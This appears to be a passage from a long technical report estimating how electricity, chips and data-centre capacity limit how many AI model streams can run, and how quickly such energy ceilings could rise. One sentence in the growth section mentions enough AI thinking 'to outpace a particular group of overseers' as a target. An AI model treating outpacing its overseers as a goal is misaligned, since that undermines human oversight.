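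By 2026, models had mostly reached the speeds he expected for 2030. On his measure of human speed, GPT-5.6 Sol runs about six times as fast as a person in Standard mode, at 54 tokens per second, and 89 times as fast in Ultrafast, at 750. If SnipVote's figures are right, Kimi K3 runs at 120 to 240 times human speed. The trade-off between speed and cost looks worse than he expected, at least judging by prices. His rule gives a 36-fold speed-up for six times the cost, while GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast gives a speed-up of at most eightfold for six times the price.

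A stream that ran 1,000 times as fast as clipped inner speech would need about 8,400 tokens per second, or 0.12 milliseconds per token. Llama 3 70B performs 320 consecutive multiplications per token, so each would have to finish in 0.37 microseconds, less than half the time a single hop between GPUs takes in Erdil's model. Reaching that speed with a model of this size would require different chips, fewer layers or several tokens per pass. Gemma 4 31B, which has fewer than half as many parameters, already runs at about 400 times human speed on Groq's chips.

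## Convert a power budget into running copies

The number of copies a power budget can run is the budget divided by the power each copy uses. The earlier estimates were about 190 watts for an ordinary stream at 50 tokens per second and up to 6.7 kilowatts for a fast one at 300 tokens per second. Fifty tokens per second is realistic for a large model. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, lists median speeds of 35 to 65 tokens per second, depending on the provider and price tier.

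### One site

The largest AI data centre by power is New Carlisle, which serves Amazon and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 megawatts of IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

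For Colossus 2, the division gives:

- 946 million watts ÷ 190 watts = about 5 million ordinary streams
- 946 million watts ÷ 6,700 watts = about 140,000 fast streams

Each fast stream runs at six times the speed, but there are only 1/35 as many, so the site's total output would fall from about 250 million tokens per second to 42 million.

The estimate of 5 million streams could be too low or too high. The 190 watts per stream include cooling, but the site's IT power does not, so the hardware could support about 6 million streams. Using the earlier average of 300 watts, which allows for long answers and idle machines, lowers the number to 3.2 million. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The site also trains models and runs experiments, which leaves less power for streams. The largest uncertainty is the energy per token,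 which could be ten times lower or higher for a particular model.

### One company

OpenAI is the only leading AI company that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in watts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At 190 watts each, 1.9 gigawatts would run 10 million streams.

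Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that 44% of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 ran finished models and the rest went to training and experiments. At that share, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 4.4 million streams.

The same article allows a check on the energy per token. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the 480,000 would draw about 540 megawatts, or 2.4 joules per token, which is reasonably close to the 3.7 joules estimated from server benchmarks. The check is loose because the article's estimate from chips alone ranged from 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which implies 0.5 to 4.6 joules per token.

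A stream isn't the same as a worker, so Epoch AI converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first method used a human thinking speed of 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thinking by 80 million people. The second used software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

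By METR's figures, one stream running continuously at 50 tokens per second does the work of 0.5 to 5 people, but only on tasks the model can do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000 workers. This estimate is lower because it assumes each worker needs as many operations as a brain, when a model needs far fewer for many tasks.

### The world

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's November 2026 outlook raised this to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

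AI accounts for only part of these totals. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI facilities make up about three quarters of the increase projected in the November outlook. These figures imply that AI used about 190 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 40% of the total, and will use about 580 terawatt-hours in 2030, or nearly 60%. The shares are approximate because they combine two editions of the forecast. The annual totals for AI correspond to average power use of 22 and 66 gigawatts, which fits Ostrovsky's figure of "tens of gigawatts" for AI in mid-2026.

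The table shows how many streams each power budget could run if all of it went to running models.

| Power budget | Gigawatts | Streams at 190 W | Streams at 300 W | Fast streams at 6.7 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 0.95 | 5 million | 3.2 million | 140,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1.04 | 5.5 million | 3.5 million | 155,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 | 10 million | 6.3 million | 280,000 |
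| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 2.3 | 12 million | 7.5 million | 340,000 |
| AI worldwide, 2025 | 22 | 120 million | 73 million | 3.3 million |
| AI worldwide, 2030 | 66 | 350 million | 220 million | 9.9 million |

The worldwide rows use average consumption and the others use capacity, so they aren't strictly comparable. The 2030 row is also based on today's energy use per token, though energy use per token has been falling quickly.

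At 3.7 joules per token, 22 gigawatts would produce about 6 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts demand at current prices between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. That much power could therefore meet even the top of the range, but only if training and other kinds of AI used little of it. The article forecasts a computing shortage soon, especially for agents that work with long histories.

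### Published estimates of AI workers

Other estimates of how many AI workers the world's chips could run differ by a factor of hundreds, largely because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Number | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| 01.me, worldwide, early 2026 | 6.8 million workers | AI companies' revenue |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million workers | Tokens produced |
| AI 2027, one company in late 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | 6% of the company's computing power |
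| Li and Bye, leading models | 33 to 171 million agents | Memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 |
| Li and Bye, an efficient open model | 1.9 billion agents | The same memory |

The lowest worldwide figure, 6.8 million AI workers, comes from 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). One of its methods estimates how many workers the industry's $90 billion of annual revenue could pay for if each produces 100 tokens per second, or 57.6 million in a 160-hour month. Together they would produce about 390 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion a month by May 2026. Google's count probably includes the text its models read, but the gap suggests that revenue is a poor guide to what the chips can do.

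Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using leading models. If these agents ran continuously, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

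Li and Bye base their estimate of 33 to 171 million agents on memory rather than power, so it needs checking against the electricity supply. Hausfather's use of a coding agent averaged about 375 watts over a working day. At that rate, their agents would draw 12 to 64 gigawatts. The top of that range is almost all the power projected for AI in 2030.

The estimate of 1.9 billion agents uses benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. At 190 watts each, the agents would need 360 gigawatts, about three times the projected average draw of all the world's data centres combined in 2030. AI's projected 66 gigawatts would give each agent 35 watts, which could be enough for an efficient model. One model in the earlier measurements would draw about 19 watts at 50 tokens per second, counting only the chips.

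AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* makes a bolder assumption about efficiency. Each of its million copies would think at 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. Together they would draw 2.5 gigawatts at 3.7 joules per token, or about 9 gigawatts by Steinhardt's rule for fast streams. The forecast has these copies using 6% of one company's computing power. If power use were proportional to computing power, the whole company would need more than 40 gigawatts even at 3.7 joules per token. The forecast therefore depends on specialised chips and better algorithms cutting the energy per token severalfold.

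Earlier predictions were in the millions. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on running 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes Aschenbrenner's suggestion of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reaches human level.

### What sets the budget in practice

A company that wants more streams needs both chips and the power to run them. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks on a timeline of two to six years. Four are in the power supply: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The other two are memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit.

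Grid connections are slow because many projects are waiting. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. In some places, the data centres in the queue would alone need more power than the grid can handle. The November outlook, as reported by Asianet Newsable, found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support. Developers won't build all of these projects.

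Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Ostrovsky notes that SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. That much power could run about 740,000 ordinary streams. But a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The IEA estimates that such a site must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is always faster. It expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030.

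Memory and packaging are the scarcest inputs to AI chip production. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Manufacturers could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer chips for phones and laptops, but little memory or packaging is left to divert. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

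At a single site, the first limit is often the grid connection, because a company can ship chips there within weeks but can't move a transmission line. Worldwide, the first limit is probably memory and packaging until the end of 2027, since a company that can't get power in Virginia can install its chips somewhere else. This is a judgement, and some evidence goes against it. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as the bottleneck in the rush to build, and Li and Bye warn that construction could delay the chips they count.

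### Ten cents of electricity in a $50 price

At the 3.7 joules per token and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, electricity accounts for about 0.2% of GPT-6 Astra's $50 list price for a million output tokens. This figure is illustrative, because Astra's real energy use is unpublished.

The share stays small under other assumptions:

| Case | Electricity (kWh) | Electricity cost | Price | Share |
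|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 joules per token, standard price | 1.0 | $0.10 | $50 | 0.2% |
| 3.7 joules per token, OpenAI's Flex price | 1.0 | $0.10 | $25 | 0.4% |
| 37 joules per token, standard price | 10 | $1.03 | $50 | 2% |
| Coding agent, including rereading | 11 | $1.11 | $310 | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that the agent rereads 260 cached tokens for each one it writes, as in the Claude Code logs that Vartziotis and colleagues studied. It uses Couch's estimate of 0.14 joules per cached token and OpenRouter's listed price of $1 per million. It doesn't count new input tokens.

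Buildings and equipment cost much more than electricity. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle at about 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs, or $32 per watt. At 190 watts, each stream needs about $6,000 of buildings and equipment, plus $166 of electricity a year. If the equipment lasts five years, the site's capital costs come to $7 billion a year, compared with a little under $1 billion for electricity at full load.

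These costs explain why companies accept expensive power. If $35 billion of equipment sits idle for a year waiting for a grid connection, the owner loses $7 billion worth of use. Tripling the price of electricity would add only $1.9 billion a year, so the owner could pay triple for more than three years and still lose less than by waiting.

Hardware and electricity together cost about 90 cents per million tokens when spread over the 1.6 billion tokens a stream writes in a year, which is far below the $50 price. Astra may need far more chip time per token than the illustrative model, and the price also has to cover training, staff, unused capacity and profit.

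A site can run short of power even when electricity is cheap, because a grid has to meet demand in its busiest hour, while the average price mostly reflects all the other hours. Ostrovsky gives an example from the United States, where the grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. A quarter of one percent of a year is 22 hours. An AI company that accepted a connection on these terms would lose almost none of its yearly output, though it couldn't choose when the losses happened.

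Capital could become the limit if investors lose confidence. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to spend 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. At New Carlisle's cost per watt, that would buy about 22 gigawatts of AI data centres, which is as much power as AI used on average worldwide in 2025. The agency says companies can no longer fund construction on this scale from their own balance sheets, so growth depends on what lenders expect AI to earn. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

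### Where the copies can run

A local power shortage matters less if the copies can run elsewhere, which depends on how often the chips have to exchange data. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre.

Suppose a company splits the chips running one stream between two buildings a kilometre apart. A model like Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token when its chips share every multiplication. If each exchange crosses the gap once, a token takes at least 1.6 milliseconds longer. That barely affects a stream that takes 20 milliseconds per token, but a stream running at 750 tokens per second has only 1.3 milliseconds per token.

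The company could instead put the first half of the model's layers in one building and the second half in the other. Each token then crosses between the buildings only twice, once to reach the later layers and once to return and start the next token. The table shows the resulting speeds in tokens per second, counting only the delay in the fibre.

| Distance | 50-token stream, every multiplication shared | 750-token stream, every multiplication shared | 50-token stream, layers divided | 750-token stream, layers divided |
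|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 50 | 670 | 50 | 750 |
| 1 kilometre | 46 | 340 | 50 | 740 |
| 10 kilometres | 28 | 58 | 50 | 700 |
| 1,000 kilometres | 0.6 | 0.6 | 33 | 88 |

A fast chain of thought should therefore run in one building, or at most on one campus. Supplying the power there is rarely a problem, because even a fast chain draws only a few kilowatts.

Separate copies don't have to exchange anything while they write, so a company can spread them across continents. They can still work as a team at that distance. A message takes about 50 milliseconds to cross 10,000 kilometres of fibre, and a copy running at ordinary speed writes two or three tokens in that time. If each copy writes a few hundred tokens between messages, the delay hardly slows the team down.

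Training a single model is harder to spread across sites than running copies of it, because the training chips have to combine their results regularly. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, while training a leading model could need 10 by the end of the decade. Companies would probably link several sites by fibre. Copies of the finished model can run at separate sites without such links, so the capacity of a single grid or power plant doesn't limit how many copies a company can run.

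### Sizing a site from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports and permits, then studies satellite images and sometimes drone or thermal images. It can estimate a site's power from the size of its cooling equipment. When it knows the number and type of chips, it gets a more reliable estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip.

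This works even for sites whose owners publish little. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. On 6 November 2026, according to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch cut its estimate of the site's power from 184 to 170 megawatts and of its computing capacity from the equivalent of 89,000 H100 chips to 81,000. It put the number of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips there at 104,700 and added 7,700 of the older 910B.

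Estimating how many copies a site could run from its power alone can be misleading, because some chips do more with each watt. The H100 server in the earlier illustration has eight chips and supports 46 streams, or 5.75 per chip. The table uses this figure to compare a count based on power with one based on chips.

| Site | Megawatts | Streams, from power | H100 equivalents | Streams, from chips |
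|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 5.5 million | 700,000 | 4.0 million |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 5.0 million | 1.2 million (implied) | 6.7 million |
| Horinger | 170 | 890,000 | 81,000 | 470,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, but its chips could run fewer streams. At Horinger, the stream count based on power is nearly twice the count based on chips. The count based on chips is also rough, because H100 equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, while the speed of writing tokens often depends on memory.

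Satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. Colossus 2 would look much the same from above whether it was running 5 million ordinary streams, running 140,000 fast ones or training a new model.

Small sites are much harder to find. Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts and warns that it can easily miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could run about 500,000 ordinary streams. By Epoch AI's rough count, the leading AI companies employed about 10,000 people in total in 2025. One ordinary stream for each of them would take 1.9 megawatts.

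## Judge how long a ceiling would last

An energy ceiling limits AI only until something raises it. Developers can raise it with more power, with chips that do more work per joule, or with models that need less computation for the same result. If the amount of thinking AI can do grows by a fixed factor each year, the time needed to close a shortfall is:

**years = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(annual growth)**

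Suppose a company wants ten times as much thinking as its power budget allows. If its capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, the shortfall closes in about 1.5 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.6, where ln is the natural logarithm). At 2.5-fold growth, it takes about 2.5 years. Epoch AI measured both rates in 2026, but for different quantities.

### The latest growth rates

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that these signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of its July quarter.

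Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of chips in use has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is faster than recent growth in sales because the period includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and old chips stay in use, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The difference arose because newer chips have improved at running agents by more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Agents reread long histories, so they benefit especially from more and faster memory. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

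Unlike these rates, figures for OpenAI separate growth in electrical power from gains in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the company tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. Its chips therefore did about a third more computation per watt each year.

That is slightly faster than the older trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that operations per joule doubled every three years at 32-bit precision, a gain of 26% a year. Shorter numbers brought further gains. On the same chip, 16-bit arithmetic was on average about 8 times as fast as 32-bit, and 4-bit about 18 times as fast. Designers can't shorten the numbers much further, since Rubin already works with 4-bit numbers.

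Individual products can far exceed the trend. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that, in Nvidia's own measurements on coding agents, Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. This is a vendor's best case, and SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's gain in low-precision arithmetic at only about 3.5-fold. But if the true gain were even a third of Nvidia's figure, a site could close a tenfold shortfall by replacing its chips, without any new power.

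The third source of growth, better models, is the hardest to measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but it compared prices per million tokens. *The Price of Progress* uses the price of running the whole benchmark, which is a better guide because reasoning models use many more tokens.

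Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the models, as chips get cheaper and companies accept thinner profit margins. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. Removing that gain from the five- to tenfold annual fall in prices leaves 3.6- to 7.2-fold, part of which comes from thinner margins. A threefold annual gain from better models is therefore a reasonable, fairly cautious guess.

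| What grows | Annual growth | Years to close a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use worldwide, 2025 to 2030 (IEA projections) | 1.25-fold | 10.5 |
| OpenAI's power capacity, 2024 and 2025 | 3-fold | 2.1 |
| Computation per watt at OpenAI | 1.33-fold | 8 |
| Work per unit of computation (guess from prices) | 3-fold | 2.1 |
| Computing power sold worldwide | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| Capacity to run agents worldwide | 4.6-fold | 1.5 |

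Power, computation per watt and work per unit of computation are separate sources of growth, so their rates multiply. Even with no new power supply, better chips and models would raise output fourfold a year, closing a tenfold shortfall in about 1.7 years. This assumes that companies can replace old chips quickly, and it applies only to work of a fixed standard. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, so the ceiling on the most advanced models rises more slowly.

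### Whether these rates can continue

AI's computing power is growing too fast to fit the electricity projections. If installed computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and computation per watt grows by a third a year, AI's power use would grow nearly 1.9-fold a year. Starting from 22 gigawatts in 2025, it would reach about 500 gigawatts in 2030, nearly eight times the 66 gigawatts that the IEA's figures imply.

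At least one of these trends has to change. If the IEA is right about power and chips improve no faster, computing power will grow only about 1.7-fold a year, and closing a tenfold shortfall through hardware alone would take about 4.5 years. This is the strongest case for a lasting energy ceiling, and even then better models would close the shortfall sooner.

Demand may also grow faster than supply. In its article on a possible computing shortage, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand grow about tenfold. At those rates, a shortfall would widen almost threefold every year. The closing-time formula works only for a fixed target, such as enough thinking to outpace a particular group of overseers. AI companies could still be short of computing power long after they had reached that target.

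### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. The cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls, so the entropy of its surroundings has to rise by at least as much, and this takes the form of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the least heat per bit is:

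**energy = k × T × ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the result is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate the minimum energy needed for arithmetic. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases about 8 bits, plus a few in the intermediate steps. Rounding up to 10 bits gives 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation.

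At its peak, a Rubin chip performs about 8.75 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so each operation uses about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly 4 million times the minimum. The H100 servers described earlier, which ran far below their peak speed, used more than 100 million times the minimum per operation.

Most of the difference comes from how chips work:

- Heat can flip a bit at random. The chance is roughly e^(−E/kT), where *E* is the energy that holds the bit in place. A bit held by only the Landauer energy flips half the time. Raising the energy about 50-fold, to one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), cuts the chance to about one in 10¹⁷.
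- One multiplication takes many switches. The writer Jacob Cannell estimates that even a minimal 8-bit multiplier needs about 10,000 transistors.
- Wires lose energy. By Cannell's figures, moving one bit a millimetre across a chip takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly as much as Rubin uses for a whole 8-bit operation.

### Cannell's argument about the brain

Cannell argued in his essays that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Hardware that matches the brain's efficiency could still improve a great deal if Yudkowsky is right, but will have made most of the possible gains if Cannell is right.

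His estimate has two main parts, the synapses and the wiring. He treats the synapses as analog multipliers that represent numbers by amounts of electric charge, and puts the minimum energy for a multiplication with 8 bits of precision at about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, the synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, carrying perhaps 10 bits per second. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, the wiring needs another watt. A brain runs on about 10 watts, so on this estimate it could become only five to ten times as efficient.

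The essay *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each of the minimum energies behind this estimate:

| Step | Cannell's minimum (electronvolts) | The reply's minimum (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit reliably | About 1 | 0.02 |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers | About 6,000 | Less than 0.32 |
| Moving a bit one nanometre | 0.1 to 1 | 0 |

The reply is right about the physics of reliability. Holding a bit steady takes a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. Cannell answers, also correctly, that ordinary computers lose all of that energy. The two positions differ by a factor of about 50.

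The second step matters most, because the two minimum energies for a multiplication differ almost 20,000-fold. According to the reply, nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply with analog signals, and a digital multiplication has to erase only a few bits. Cannell objects that this ignores the transistors and wires of a real multiplier. A digital multiplier with 10,000 transistors, each using one electronvolt, would use more energy than his analog one. His argument is stronger for hardware that anyone knows how to build.

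But Cannell's figure depends heavily on the assumption of 8-bit precision. In an analog device, each extra bit of precision takes four times as much energy. He cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in one brain region at about 5 bits, which would lower the minimum 64-fold, but he argues that the most precise synapses dominate the total. The estimate also takes the number of synaptic operations as given, so it can't rule out a method of thinking that needs fewer.

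On wiring, according to the reply, moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light in optical fibre and current in superconductors come close to this. Cannell accepts the point but argues that optical parts are far too large for the connections inside a chip, and that superconductors are impractical.

Cannell's wiring figure matches real on-chip wires, but even copper wires can use less energy. One commenter pointed out that a 10-gigabit Ethernet cable can carry data 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 × 10⁻²¹ to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than his figure. The cable is much thicker than a wire on a chip, though, and a chip or a brain may not have room for such thick wires.

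Cannell later agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning machines that lose the energy of every bit they erase. With that qualification, he and Yudkowsky could both be roughly right. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and each operation erases 10 bits, the Landauer limit is 30 microwatts. A brain uses 10 to 20 watts, which is 300,000 to 700,000 times as much and close to Yudkowsky's million. Cannell's limit of one or two watts applies to a machine built much like a brain or a present-day chip.

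An energy ceiling on AI depends on how far chips can improve, and even Cannell's figures leave a lot of room. Rubin uses about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a total, which counts as two operations. That is more than 200 times Cannell's minimum energy for a synapse. If chips closed that gap, the illustrative 190-watt stream would draw about one watt, and a one-gigawatt site could run a billion such streams.

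A company can also run more chips without making them more efficient. When a critic raised this, Cannell replied that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end chips a year. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million chips of just two types, the GB200 and GB300, by the end of 2025.

### Forethought's estimate of the distance to the limits

Forethought, a research organisation, estimates how far AI could progress before it reaches physical limits. Forethought measures progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as equivalent to more computation. It calls the work a rough research note and sets aside regulation and other human constraints.

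| Component | Possible increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² | Learning more efficiently than a human brain |
| Chip technology | About 10² with current methods, 10⁶ in total | Epoch AI's estimate of 200-fold, then the Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10⁵ | A larger share of electricity, then much more solar power |
| Chip production in space | A further 10⁹ | Capturing all the energy the Sun emits |

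Multiplied together, these allow a 10²³-fold increase on Earth and 10³²-fold with the whole output of the Sun.

Software is the largest component on Earth, but its estimate has the weakest support. A person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ FLOP, while Forethought projected that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful in both, software could improve 10⁵-fold just by learning as efficiently as people do. Forethought adds another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for better training data and for algorithms better than the brain's. Cannell would expect far less, because he thinks the brain's software is reasonably efficient too, though he admits that this argument is less firm than the one about hardware. The estimate is for training, so it doesn't show how much energy per token could fall.

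The chip estimate is sounder. Its 200-fold improvement with current methods is close to the gap from Rubin to Cannell's minimum, although the two figures come from different reasoning. At OpenAI's recent gain of a third a year, chips would take about 18 years to improve 200-fold and more than 50 to get near the Landauer limit. AI that helps design chips could shorten both times.

AI has already used part of the room for growth in its electricity use. Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could reach 10% to 30%, a 100-fold increase. AI's share in 2025 was about 0.6% according to the IEA's figures, so its use could grow roughly 17- to 50-fold before the world has to generate more electricity.

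### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer would avoid erasing information by using only steps that can be undone. It would clear intermediate results by running the steps backwards, and recover most of the energy used to represent them. In principle, this could reduce the energy per operation to below the Landauer limit.

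The saving depends on working slowly. Charging a wire pushes current through its resistance, and faster charging turns more of the energy into heat. In circuits designed to recover energy, taking ten times as long over each step cuts the energy lost per step roughly tenfold, until leakage from the transistors outweighs the gain.

A company that slowed its chips tenfold would need ten times as many to do the same work. At a site like New Carlisle, where buildings and equipment already cost about seven times as much as electricity, the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity they saved. A chain of thought that now runs at 50 tokens per second would also slow to 5. Cannell doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical at room temperature, and describes the field as little more than one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students.

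## Work out what extra thinking buys

A higher energy ceiling lets AI produce more tokens, but more tokens don't always bring better results. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five AI agents the same 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The most successful agent used the fewest tokens:

| Model | Problems solved | Tokens written (millions) | All tokens (millions) | Cost at list prices |
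|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.92 | 37 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 7.15 | 211 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 5.76 | 607 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 23.0 | 1,026 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 9.69 | 972 | $312 |

DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as many tokens as Astra and solved 22 fewer problems. Each agent tried each problem only once, so chance could explain a gap of two or three problems, but not 22.

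*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways a single model can use extra tokens: making several independent attempts, revising one answer repeatedly, and reasoning for longer before answering. Revising and longer reasoning both lengthen a single chain of thought, while independent attempts can run at the same time.

### Longer chains of thought

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, gives the usual rule of thumb that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the computation used. By this rule, going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as many extra tokens.

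The gain also depends on how hard the task is for the model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model too weak for a task mostly repeats its failures, and a strong one has little left to gain. Extra thinking helps most when a model can already find the answer some of the time.

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, calculated how much energy such gains take. Their formula for one response is:

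*joules = a × input + b × (input × output + output² ÷ 2) + c × output*

Input and output are numbers of tokens, and *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the model's design. The output² term reflects the growing history that the chip rereads for every new token. The team applied the formula to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and took its scores on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from another study:

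| Tokens written | Accuracy | Joules per token | Joules per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 0.044 | 89 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 0.074 | 299 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 0.117 | 817 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 0.155 | 1,472 |
| 11,896 | 46% | 0.190 | 2,265 |

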